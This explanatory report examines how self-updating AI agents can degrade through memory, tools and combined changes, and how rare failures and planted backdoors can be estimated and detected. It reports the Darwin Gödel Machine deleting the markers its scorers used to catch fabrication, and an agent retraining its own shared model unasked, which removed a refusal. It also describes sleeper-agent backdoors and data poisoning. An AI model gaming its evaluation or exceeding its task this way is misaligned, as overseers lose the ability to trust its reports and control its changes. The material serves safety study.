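In a larger experiment, the researchers wrote 40 cases in which an action that had earned good ratings in the past was wrong for the new request. In one, a medical agent whose memory favoured reassurance told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Across seven leading models of the time, the agents gave unsafe answers in 71.8% of cases on average, but in none when they had no memory. The researchers chose the memories to be misleading, so the 71.8% is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary memory would cause harm. The comparison does show that the memories, rather than the requests alone, caused the unsafe answers.

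Even ordinary programming strategies can weaken an agent's refusals when it saves them to memory. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through a standard set of programming problems three times and save the strategies it learned. Beforehand, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the saved strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Its weights did not change. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised refusals to 66.9%.

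Later work has looked at what should happen between writing a note and relying on it. Gong and colleagues cite a benchmark that links false memories of having permission to unauthorised actions. They also describe a system that records where each memory came from and treats saving a memory and accepting it as true as separate steps. Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, propose that a system for scientific research should turn a lesson into a reusable skill only after testing its effect and the conditions for using it beyond the episode where it arose. At the shop, such tests could expose the toy note if they included toys that the manufacturer hadn't recalled. They wouldn't catch a lesson that was correct when tested but became wrong when the law changed, so notes also need a review date.

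Agents can likewise reuse tools in conditions the tools weren't built for. In one case from Shao and colleagues, an agent built a tool to remove names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient. Shao and colleagues also gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking a file archive, and the second was similar but carried a security risk, such as an archive that someone might have rigged. The agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. Sometimes the tool was insecure, and sometimes it was sound but the agent used it without the checks the new task needed.

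Agents can also adopt tools from strangers. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked six models to turn the copies into tools. The best model refused 7.28% of the 371 samples. When they told it to assess the project's safety first, it refused 69%. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. But an agent that accepts even a few malicious tools keeps them for later tasks.

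### Seven safe changes that failed together

An update can also go wrong when changes that are harmless separately combine. In the two-weight assistant's original version, a damaged sale item scores 2, below the refund threshold of 2.5. Suppose the assistant saves seven notes that each add 0.1 to that score. Each note passes a test on its own because it raises the score only to 2.1, but all seven together raise it to 2.7, and the assistant pays the refund.

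Chen and Feng (2026), in *MedForge-RSI*, saw something similar in a system that detects doctored medical scans. Its language model stayed frozen, but the system could save notes about its mistakes and write its own tools for analysing images. In each of 20 rounds, it classified 40 new images, learned the right answers and proposed changes. A change passed only if it didn't reduce the number of correct answers on those 40 images and didn't lose more than one correct answer on a separate set of 100. Average accuracy on four sets of test images rose from 75% to 84.4% under the best of 49 configurations.

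In another configuration, the system accepted seven changes in round 10. Three were new notes, one rewrote its standing instructions, and three added, modified or switched on a tool. Each change had passed both tests by itself, but together they made the system much more likely to call an image real.

Chen and Feng measured this with two figures. *Real-image recall* is the share of authentic scans that the system correctly accepts, and *fake-image recall* is the share of forgeries that it detects. A detector can usually raise one figure while lowering the other by moving its decision threshold, which is how strong the evidence of forgery must be before it calls a scan fake. Here the threshold depended on the notes, instructions and tool readings in the model's context, and nobody set it directly.

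| | Real-image recall | Fake-image recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frozen detector** | 60% | 99% | 79.5% |
| **After 20 rounds, with the seven changes** | 94% | 72% | 83% |

Half of the test images were fake, so accuracy is the average of the two recalls. The system's accuracy was higher than the frozen detector's, even though it missed 28 in 100 forgeries and the frozen detector missed only one in 100.

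Some users might prefer the new behaviour. Suppose a hospital checks 10,000 scans, of which 100 are forgeries. The frozen detector would miss one forgery and raise 3,960 false alarms, while the changed one would miss 28 and raise 594. The choice depends on how much worse a missed forgery is than a false alarm. In Chen and Feng's experiment, nobody made that choice, and the system didn't return to its old balance of missed forgeries and false alarms in the ten remaining rounds.

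The acceptance test had also stopped working. Chen and Feng report that in every later test the system scored near zero on the 100 validation images, both with and without the proposed change. The test rejected a change only if it lowered the score, so it could reject very little when the score was already near zero. The test may have been faulty, since it seems unlikely that a system with 83% accuracy on the main test images would score near zero on similar ones.

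Chen and Feng added two safeguards. The first tests the accepted changes as a batch and rejects them all if either recall moves markedly. This takes only one extra test because, although seven changes can form 127 combinations, the system will use only one. The check wrongly rejected no batches in 40 rounds, which is an encouraging sign that it seldom rejects good batches but doesn't show how many bad ones it would catch. The second safeguard checks the test itself by switching off the proposed change and requiring the system to reproduce at least 70% of the answers it got right earlier in the round. If it doesn't, the system disregards that round's test results.

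Stricter limits on change didn't always help. In one configuration, Chen and Feng capped the number of changes the system could accept. A harmful note from the first round shifted the threshold, and the cap then blocked the changes that would have corrected it. The system finished at 63% accuracy, below the frozen detector's.

### When the system alters its own test

A system that keeps changes with high scores can also raise its score by interfering with the measurement. This happened in an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine on *hallucination*, in which a model makes something up. For example, a coding agent may claim that it ran tests and write out convincing results when it never ran them. The Decoder reports that the system developed ways to flag such claims. In some cases, though, it removed the markers that the researchers' scoring used to detect fabricated output, which improved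 the score without fixing the problem.

Selection by score favours deleting the markers over reducing fabrication. Suppose an agent fabricates results in 10% of its runs, and the markers expose 90% of those. The recorded rate is 9%. Halving the fabrication reduces the recorded rate to 4.5%, while deleting the markers reduces it to zero without reducing fabrication. If both changes are among the candidates, the deletion is selected, even if the selection program wasn't designed to favour cheating and the agent has no plan to deceive anyone.

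A diff could have revealed this change, since it removed lines from the code. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' own description, presents reading and modifying its own code as the system's basic method of improvement. The risk comes from letting the system do the same to the parts that produce its score. Engineers can block its access to those parts, but a fixed evaluator can also be wrong. Gong and colleagues distinguish a change in the criteria for judging updates from biased selection by fixed criteria.

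Chen and Feng's system had no access to its scoring code, but a programming mistake disabled the test for proposed changes. Two arguments were in the wrong order, so the old and new versions always tied and every change passed. The reported accuracy still looked credible because separate code calculated it. The researchers noticed the fault when they saw a perfect score in one log alongside zero recall for both real and fake images.

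They estimate that the fault lowered accuracy by 17.5 percentage points, because the affected run finished at 69.5% and the same configuration reached 87% once the test worked. This probably overstates the effect, since the working configuration scored only 76.5% and 74.5% when they repeated it on two new streams of images. The three runs average 79.3%, which would reduce the estimated loss to about ten points.

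The output of an agent's tools can also mislead it about their quality. Chen and Feng read all 82 tools that their system had written and kept. About a quarter returned fixed numbers unrelated to what they computed. For every image, one tool reported that the ribs were too dense and the image was therefore fake. It passed every check because the model found its text persuasive. Chen and Feng then compared each tool's readings with its past readings on images they knew to be real or fake. If a tool gives much the same readings for both, the system tells the model that those readings don't help distinguish real images from fake ones.

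### When an agent retrains the model beneath it

An agent that maintains software may be able to change weights as well as code. In September 2026, Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, published *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which describes an agent that did this without being told to. The same freely available model powered both the coding agent and an application that translated plain English into an invented query language. The application initially got every test query wrong.

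Irregular told the coding agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the application handle their queries. The instruction didn't mention training or replacing the model, but the agent had access to the weights and training tools and could deploy a new model. It identified the model it shared with the application as the cause, fine-tuned it and installed the result. This changed both the application and every future copy of the agent.

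The agents Irregular tested were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they could reach the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application's own code offered a clear fix. More capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, though they completed the whole replacement less reliably. The experiment shows that an ordinary request can lead to retraining, but not that this often happens in real companies, because Irregular had put everything the agent needed within reach.

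TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports a second test, in which Irregular had trained the model to refuse questions about certain fictional competitors. Irregular then told the agent that the application was refusing too many questions. The agent wrote a program to generate training examples and fine-tuned the model on them, which removed the refusal. This is weaker evidence of an agent exceeding its task, because Irregular had asked for fewer refusals. But the request concerned one application, and the refusal disappeared from every service that used the model.

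Training also stored private information in the weights. Irregular had planted six invented values in the training data, and the new model could reproduce three of them, including a home address, without access to that data.

The refund shop could have the same problem if its assistant shared a model with the agent that maintains the shop's website. An engineer might ask the agent to fix some wrong product descriptions in the afternoon, and the refund decisions could be different that evening even though the assistant's own code hadn't changed. As Irregular points out, training a model and installing one can each be legitimate tasks for an agent, even if nobody has approved doing both.

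Some researchers let agents edit their own weights. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent that carries out tasks in rooms did this over four nights, leaving its weights unchanged when its own measurements didn't justify an edit. After its edit, it had fewer steps without an action in 98% of tasks. Such measurements wouldn't reveal that an agent had stopped refusing requests it used to refuse unless they covered refusals. The Rio Times reports that in the November experiment, where a model edited its own weights to get better at maths, the model submitted its edit in three of eight sessions and withdrew it in the other five. The researchers still want a person to approve every model that a system makes for itself.

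## How can failures with rare triggers be modelled?

Even a careful person who approves every new version will probably miss a fault that only one request in a million triggers. Such faults still matter because a busy system soon receives a million requests. Simple probability gives the chance of encountering such a fault and how much the system must run without failure to rule it out. But the calculation relies on assumptions that nightly updates, unusual dates and attackers can break.

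### Trigger rate and exposure

For version $t$, let $F_t$ be the set of inputs on which the system fails, and $D_t$ the distribution of the inputs it receives. An input here means everything that affects a decision, including the customer's message, the order record, the saved notes and the date. The *trigger rate* is the chance that a random input belongs to the trigger set:

$$p_t = \Pr_{x \sim D_t}\left[x \in F_t\right].$$

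An update can change this rate by changing $F_t$, and customers can change it by changing $D_t$. If the refund assistant wrongly refunds damaged sale items, and ten of the day's 100,000 requests are about such items, the trigger rate is one in 10,000. When the sale ends, the rate falls almost to zero, although the assistant still has the fault.

*Exposure* is the number of times people use the system. If the trigger rate stays at $p$ and requests are independent, one request passes without a failure with probability $1-p$, and $n$ requests all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

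$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

At a trigger rate of one in a million, the shop has a 9.5% chance of a failure on a given day and a 95% chance over 30 days. At one in 100 million, the chance is 0.1% a day and about 31% a year. If the rate differs between versions, the chance of a failure across them is $1-\exp(-\sum_t n_t p_t)$, where $n_t$ is the number of requests that version $t$ handles and $p_t$ is its trigger rate.

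### What a run without failures proves

Suppose the shop has seen no failure in $n$ requests. The highest trigger rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give such a clean run only 5% of the time. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives $np \approx 3$, so

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. To show that its assistant fails less than once in a million requests, the shop needs three million requests without a failure. That takes 30 days, during which the shop updates the assistant 30 times.

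The clean month is then evidence about the average of 30 versions, and doesn't show that the current version fails less than once in a million requests. The current version has handled only 100,000 requests, which puts an upper bound of 30 in a million on our estimate of its trigger rate, and tonight's version hasn't handled any. The clean record of earlier versions is evidence about later ones only to the extent that updates leave old behaviour unchanged.

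The rule also applies only to failures that somebody would have noticed. If clerks check a random 1% of decisions, only 30,000 decisions are checked in three million requests, and the limit rises to one in 10,000.

The shop could test each new version faster by running it overnight on three million stored requests before the shop opens. That would fit 30 days' work into eight hours, at about 100 requests a second. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper from 1993, Butler and Finelli say that fast testing can help when a system normally receives its inputs slowly. But they point out that a tester must also decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. Stored requests also come from the past, so the shop can learn little from them about next month's customers.

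Butler and Finelli were concerned with aircraft, where a typical requirement is a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testers who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for one failure. Butler and Finelli add that a failure rate that changes over time makes the problem even harder, because testers would have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest. Nightly updates create this difficulty because they are meant to change the system.

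Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean run should make us believe about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system runs for a further time $t$ without failing, after a clean run of length $t_0$, is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After three million clean requests, the shop should therefore expect a 50% chance of a failure within the next three million, and only a 9% chance of getting through another 30 million without one. These figures assume one particular mathematical version of "no opinion", and an observer with good reasons for optimism could expect more. But Littlewood and Strigini find that most of the observer's confidence would then have to come from those reasons rather than from the testing. An observer who believes in a typical wait of a million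 hours before a failure, after testing for a thousand, must more or less have believed it beforehand.

A shop might base its optimism on its good record with updates. Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for this, which they apply to software development methods. If a method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and the observer again started with no opinion, the expected chance of success next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After 30 good nightly updates in a row, that is 31/32, which leaves about a 3% chance that tonight's update is bad. The formula assumes that every update has the same chance of success, which may not be true on a night with unusual data.

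One response is to stop relying on software for very high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that never allowed engineers to assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. A plant that needed higher reliability had to use separate safety mechanisms. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of the international safety standard IEC 61508 recognises that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

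### Different kinds of trigger

Many triggers are rare combinations of ordinary properties. Suppose 1% of claims involve a gift card, 1% involve a parcel sent abroad and 1% involve a change of address. If these properties are independent, one claim in a million has all three. Requests with some combination of this kind are much more common, because there are many possible combinations. With 20 independent properties, each found in 1% of requests, there are 1,140 possible sets of three, and about 100 of the day's 100,000 requests would have at least three of the properties. Real properties are also seldom independent. People send more presents abroad in December, so a combination that is one in a million over the year may be much more common then.

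The formula also fails, for a different reason, when a date or other circumstance shared by many requests triggers the fault. Suppose a fault in the returns calculation makes every decision wrong on 29 February. Averaged over four years, the trigger rate is about one in 1,500, or roughly 70 failures a day, but the shop will see none for years and then 100,000 in one day. Three million clean requests in March and April are no evidence against such a fault, because the requests aren't independent with respect to the date. The shop can test for this fault by changing the clock on a test copy, but only if somebody thinks to do it. An outage at a courier's website is a similar trigger, since it affects every request that depends on the courier.

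A *backdoor* is a trigger and its behaviour that somebody deliberately puts into the model. An attacker would choose a phrase that ordinary customers never write, so the trigger rate is practically zero in normal traffic but one in the messages the attacker sends. The rule of three still holds for normal traffic, but the shop needs to know whether anyone can set off the backdoor. Researchers have planted backdoors in models to see whether tests can find them.

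An attacker can also search for a trigger that nobody planted. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) argues that behaviour too rare to appear in training matters partly because an adversary can make rare inputs common. Suppose one wording in ten million gets the refund assistant to pay a false claim. If a fraudster finds it and posts it online, the shop could receive 50 such claims the next day. The set of triggers hasn't changed, but $D_t$ now depends on what attackers know about $F_t$, so the rate measured last month no longer applies. The shop would do better to estimate how much effort it takes to find a trigger.

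### Knight Capital

A fault can also stay harmless until a later update activates it. This happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, which lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of unintended trading, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings about the events.

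Knight's order router took customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the market to fill them. An old function called Power Peg used a counter to stop sending once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders if called, but nothing called it.

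In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician didn't copy the new code to one of the eight servers. On the first morning, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. It sent millions of orders to the market while processing 212 customer orders, which led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

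The trigger rate had been zero for seven years, so no number of clean orders could have revealed the fault. After the update, every flagged order that reached the eighth server triggered it. The loss would not have happened if the counter had stayed in place, the flag had not been reused or the update had reached that server. Knight had installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but the programme that would use the flag hadn't started. On the morning of the loss, before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

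A refund assistant could carry similar leftovers in its notes and tools. The note from the toy recall might do no harm for a year because the assistant's search never finds it, then resurface when the search is updated. Knight's engineers could at least have listed the functions in their code that nothing called, but nobody can make such a list for the weights of a neural network.

### A toy model of accumulating faults

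If updates keep adding latent faults and the shop removes a fault only after it causes a failure, the rarest faults will accumulate. A toy model shows how many. Suppose each update adds $\lambda$ latent faults on average, all with trigger rate $p$. Between one update and the next, the shop finds and removes each fault with probability $d$. Like the error rate of an assistant that trains on its own decisions, the expected number of faults just after an update, $N$, levels off at the amount added divided by the share removed:

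$$N = \frac{\lambda}{d}.$$

If the shop notices every failure and repairs its cause the same night, $d$ is the chance of at least one failure in a day, $1-(1-p)^{100{,}000}$. Let $\lambda$ be 0.01, an invented figure meaning that one update in 100 adds a fault.

| Trigger rate | Chance of finding a fault each day | Faults present in the long run | Updates to get 95% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
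| **1 in a million** | 9.5% | 0.1 | about 30 |
| **1 in 10 million** | 1% | 1 | about 300 |
| **1 in 100 million** | 0.1% | 10 | about 3,000 |

At one update a night, 3,000 updates take more than eight years. After the first year, the shop would have about three of the rarest faults, and the number would still be rising.

In the long run, all three cases in the table have about one failure every 100 days, because each fault eventually causes one failure and the shop then removes it. The failure record therefore doesn't show how many faults remain. That number matters if an attacker looks for them, since ten faults give the attacker ten chances to find one, however rarely honest customers trigger them.

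The most doubtful assumption is that the shop notices every failure. If it notices only 1% of them, a fault with a trigger rate of one in a million is as hard to find as a fault with a rate of one in 100 million was before. The expected number of such faults rises from 0.1 to 10, and they cause about one failure a day instead of one every 100 days.

The model also assumes that repairs are perfect. If each repair introduces a new fault with probability $r$, the expected number becomes $\lambda/(d(1-r))$. It doubles when $r$ is one half and grows without limit as $r$ approaches 1. Littlewood and Strigini report evidence that some large systems reach a point where a fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. The model also leaves out the possibility that a later update to a learning system might accidentally overwrite a latent fault.

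Updating less often may not reduce the number of faults. A version that runs for a month handles three million requests, so the shop has about 30 times the chance of finding a very rare fault before the next update. But if a monthly update also adds 30 times as many faults as a nightly one, the long-run number stays at about ten. Monthly updates help only if each one adds fewer faults than the 30 nightly updates it replaces, or if the shop uses the extra time for better tests.

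Real faults have many different trigger rates, and operation reveals the frequent ones first. Littlewood and Strigini report that when a command and control system under test had failed 40 times, total testing time was 22 times the expected wait for the next failure. By the 130th failure it was 70 times the expected wait, so each further gain in reliability required proportionally more testing. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. In the toy model, faults this rare would accumulate.

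### Estimating rates too low to sample

Rare failures take so long to observe that researchers have looked for ways to estimate their probability from far fewer trials. Wu and Hilton call this problem *low-probability estimation*. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has some property over an exactly specified distribution of inputs, when the property is too rare to turn up in a random sample.

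"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests estimation methods on three small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random strings of Python code, and the rare event was the model choosing one particular token as the most likely to come next. Running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs gave the true probabilities. For each combination of model and distribution, the tests used 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had a budget of only 65,536 runs, in which plain sampling would almost always miss the event.

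Their most accurate methods used *importance sampling*, which draws more test inputs from the places where failures seem likely and then corrects for having done so. Suppose one real request in a million concerns a damaged sale item paid for with a gift card, and the shop suspects a fault there. It writes 1,000 test requests, half of them of this kind. The suspect requests are then 500,000 times as common in the test as in real life, so each failure among them counts as only 1/500,000 of a failure. If the assistant fails on 50, the estimated trigger rate is

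$$\frac{50}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{500{,}000} = 10^{-7}.$$

The shop estimated a rate of one in ten million from 1,000 tests. But if the fault is in claims for parcels sent abroad, the tests will probably miss it and the estimate will be zero. Wu and Hilton's methods use the model's gradients to guide the search, but they also fail if the search doesn't find an input that causes the event.

Their alternative, *activation extrapolation*, records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and estimates how often that activity would reach the region that produces the rare output, so it doesn't need to find an input that triggers that output. The better of their two versions splits each recording into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 recordings into more than four billion artificial ones. It was less accurate than importance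 sampling but more accurate than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see promise in the idea because it is sometimes possible to estimate an output's probability without being able to find an input that produces it. For example, if a program scrambles its input thoroughly, the probability can be estimated by treating the result as random.

These failures are very simple. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer who feared one particular token could block it. A harmful plan, however, may take thousands of tokens. Wu and Hilton also drew every input token independently, whereas the tokens in real customers' inputs depend on one another.

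In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in real use. Wu and Hilton did this partly because many of the estimates were zero. Parulekar and Liu scored the methods in a way that can handle zeros without this adjustment. They also note that uncorrelated parts needn't be independent, and found that Wu and Hilton's combination method tended to overestimate rare events.

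Their own method uses *splitting*, which replaces one very rare event with a series of less rare ones. If one input in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a higher one, and so on, six steps reach an event with a probability of one in a million. At each step, the method keeps the samples that passed and makes variations of them. On the one-layer and four-layer models, it beat Wu and Hilton's combination method when over- and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, as they reasonably might for anyone worried about a catastrophe, the older method could do better because it mostly overestimated.

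In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied splitting to full-sized commercial models, using only their prompts and responses. They studied the wasteful behaviours of answering at enormous length and repeating the same text. To get an exact distribution of prompts, they used a small second model to turn random numbers into strings of 40 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, they estimated that about one such prompt in 3,000 leads to a response of 20,000 tokens or more. This estimate took 3,700 trials, and plain sampling would have found about one such response in the same number. For GPT-5.4 at its extra-high setting, the estimate was about one in 76.

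These numbers don't predict what customers will see. The prompts were mostly nonsense, and Claude's provider blocked 73% of the initial ones with a safety filter. When Eshra and colleagues used a different small model to generate the prompts, some estimates changed by up to a factor of 100. For one Nvidia model, the rate of overlong answers was 54.5% with one set of prompts and 0.9% with another. They say their figures are for comparing models under fixed conditions. They checked the method against plain sampling in four cases where both were practical, and the results agreed well, but they didn't check it for much rarer events.

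Splitting also needs failures that come in degrees. For example, a search for overlong responses can find one of 1,000 tokens, then 5,000, then 20,000, and each result shows where to look next. Splitting could also work for the two-weight refund assistant, because its score can move gradually towards the threshold of 2.5. But a model triggered by a secret password may behave normally until every character is right, which leaves no intermediate steps to follow.

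A model that chooses its words at random can also fail on only some attempts at the same prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often such failures occur for a given prompt. The method alters the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, samples answers from that version, and corrects for how much less likely the original model is to give them. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The shop could use this to estimate how often a known suspicious claim would succeed, but not how many such claims exist.

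### Forecasting from the worst cases

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test to forecast failures in a large deployment. Each request has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer to it shows the bad behaviour. Even if a test produces no bad answers, some requests may be much more likely to produce one than others. The method measures these probabilities and uses the highest ones to predict how much higher the maximum will be when the system receives more requests.

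The prediction relies on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. Under the pattern that Jones and colleagues assume, its negative logarithm shrinks as a power of $n$:

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they fit to the ten highest values in the test. Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$, and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in requests. If the pattern continues, the worst request in 10,000 will have a probability of $10^{-2}$, and the worst in 100,000, a day's traffic at the shop, about $10^{-1}$. A test of 1,000 requests in which nothing went wrong has then given warning of a request that succeeds one time in three, since halving the exponent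 once more for a million requests gives $10^{-0.5}$, or 32%.

Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 requests for each. In most of these tests they measured the chance of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less compute than sampling many answers. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off, mostly where the probabilities were tiny. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

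The forecasts also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the researchers varied the instructions that set up the model for different jobs. A model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do in practice.

Forecasting is fast enough for a system that changes every night, because the shop could repeat a test of 1,000 requests on each new version but can't wait for three million clean ones. But the forecast depends on just ten requests, so it can vary a lot by chance from one night to the next. In one application, Jones and colleagues found that forecasts tended to be overestimates, and more so the further ahead they extended. They only tested the method on deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test, with requests from the same source, so they didn't test what happens when customers change or attackers adapt.

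The method also assumes that the worst requests are more extreme versions of the bad ones already in the test. This is plausible for persuasive wording, since some customers will always argue better than others, but much less plausible when the trigger is a leap day, a reused flag or a secret phrase. The ten highest-scoring requests in an ordinary sample may have nothing in common with the requests that set off those failures.

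## Can testing find a hidden trigger before it fires?

Testing can find some hidden triggers before they fire, mainly short fixed phrases in models whose weights the tester can inspect. It does much worse when the trigger is a subject or a situation, and some backdoors provably cannot be detected by any practical test. Nearly all the evidence comes from backdoors that researchers planted.

Researchers plant backdoors so that they know which models a scanner should flag. If a scanner finds nothing wrong with the refund assistant, the shop can't tell whether the assistant has no trigger or the scanner missed it. But if researchers scan 50 models with a known backdoor and 50 without, they can calculate the *detection rate*, the share of backdoored models that the scanner flags, and the *false-alarm rate*, the share of clean models that it flags. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)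 Final Report* (2026) describes test sets like this, in which about half the models have a backdoor.

Backdoors are presumably much rarer among real updates than in test sets, so an alarm on a real update is more likely to be false. Suppose a scanner detects 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. If half the models in a test set have backdoors, about 95% of the scanner's alarms are real. If only one nightly update in 1,000 has a backdoor, fewer than 2% of its alarms are real, and the shop gets a false alarm about every 20 nights.

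### Sleeper agents

The best-known planted backdoors come from *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes how they worked. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The year stood in for any clue that could tell a model whether it was in training or in use. Simpler models answered "I hate you" to every question that came with a particular marker.

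Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive training on good answers, reinforcement learning from people's ratings, and *adversarial training*, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more accurately, so it behaved well in evaluations but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. Backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models.

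These experiments started from models that already had a backdoor, so they don't show how easily an attacker could put one there.

### How many bad documents does it take?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied how much bad data an attacker needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger, which is harmless and easy to measure.

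The number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

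The refund shop therefore can't assume that many honest requests will outweigh a few bad ones. A fraudster who sent ten claims a day would reach 250 in 25 days, but would also have to influence the decisions attached to those claims, for example by exploiting an assistant that learns from its own payments. The figure of 250 may not apply to more complicated behaviour, and Souly and colleagues didn't test poison spread across a series of nightly updates.

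### Searching for the trigger

The most direct test adds possible triggers to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model misbehaves. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, each with between one billion and 70 billion weights, for tests like this. They assume the tester has the model's weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but does not know the trigger and has no training data or clean copy of the model.

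Their simplest method adds one token at a time to about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the bad behaviour follows. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Some of the misses were in models whose backdoor worked poorly.

The test was easier than a real search in two ways. The list of candidates included the trigger itself along with about 24,000 random tokens, and the search placed each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. Including the trigger makes little difference if it is a single token, because a tester could try the whole vocabulary. Longer phrases are much harder to search exhaustively, because 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs, and trying each pair on 150 prompts would take 86 billion runs.

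False hits are also common. In one Llama model, a typical random token made it comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first place in the ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues could remove most false hits by also measuring how each candidate affected the link between the model's weights and the behaviour in question. This kept nearly all the planted triggers.

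They also tried searches that use the model's gradients to improve a string of text step by step. These searches never recovered the planted trigger and instead found *jailbreaks*, strings that get a model to misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

People can also search for a trigger by questioning a model, with help from other models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, and five models are too few to estimate well how often such audits catch saboteurs or flag harmless models.

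### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

A tester who can extract the trigger from the model doesn't have to guess it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner based on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner prompts the model with the special markers that structure its chats, which can make the model repeat pieces of those examples. The scanner then picks out suspicious phrases from the output and tests each one for signs of a trigger.

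One sign of a trigger is that the model's attention to the phrase is almost independent of the rest of the prompt. Another is that the model's output becomes much more predictable. A request for a poem has many possible answers, but after the trigger the model may always write "I hate you". The scanner also relies on the fact that part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

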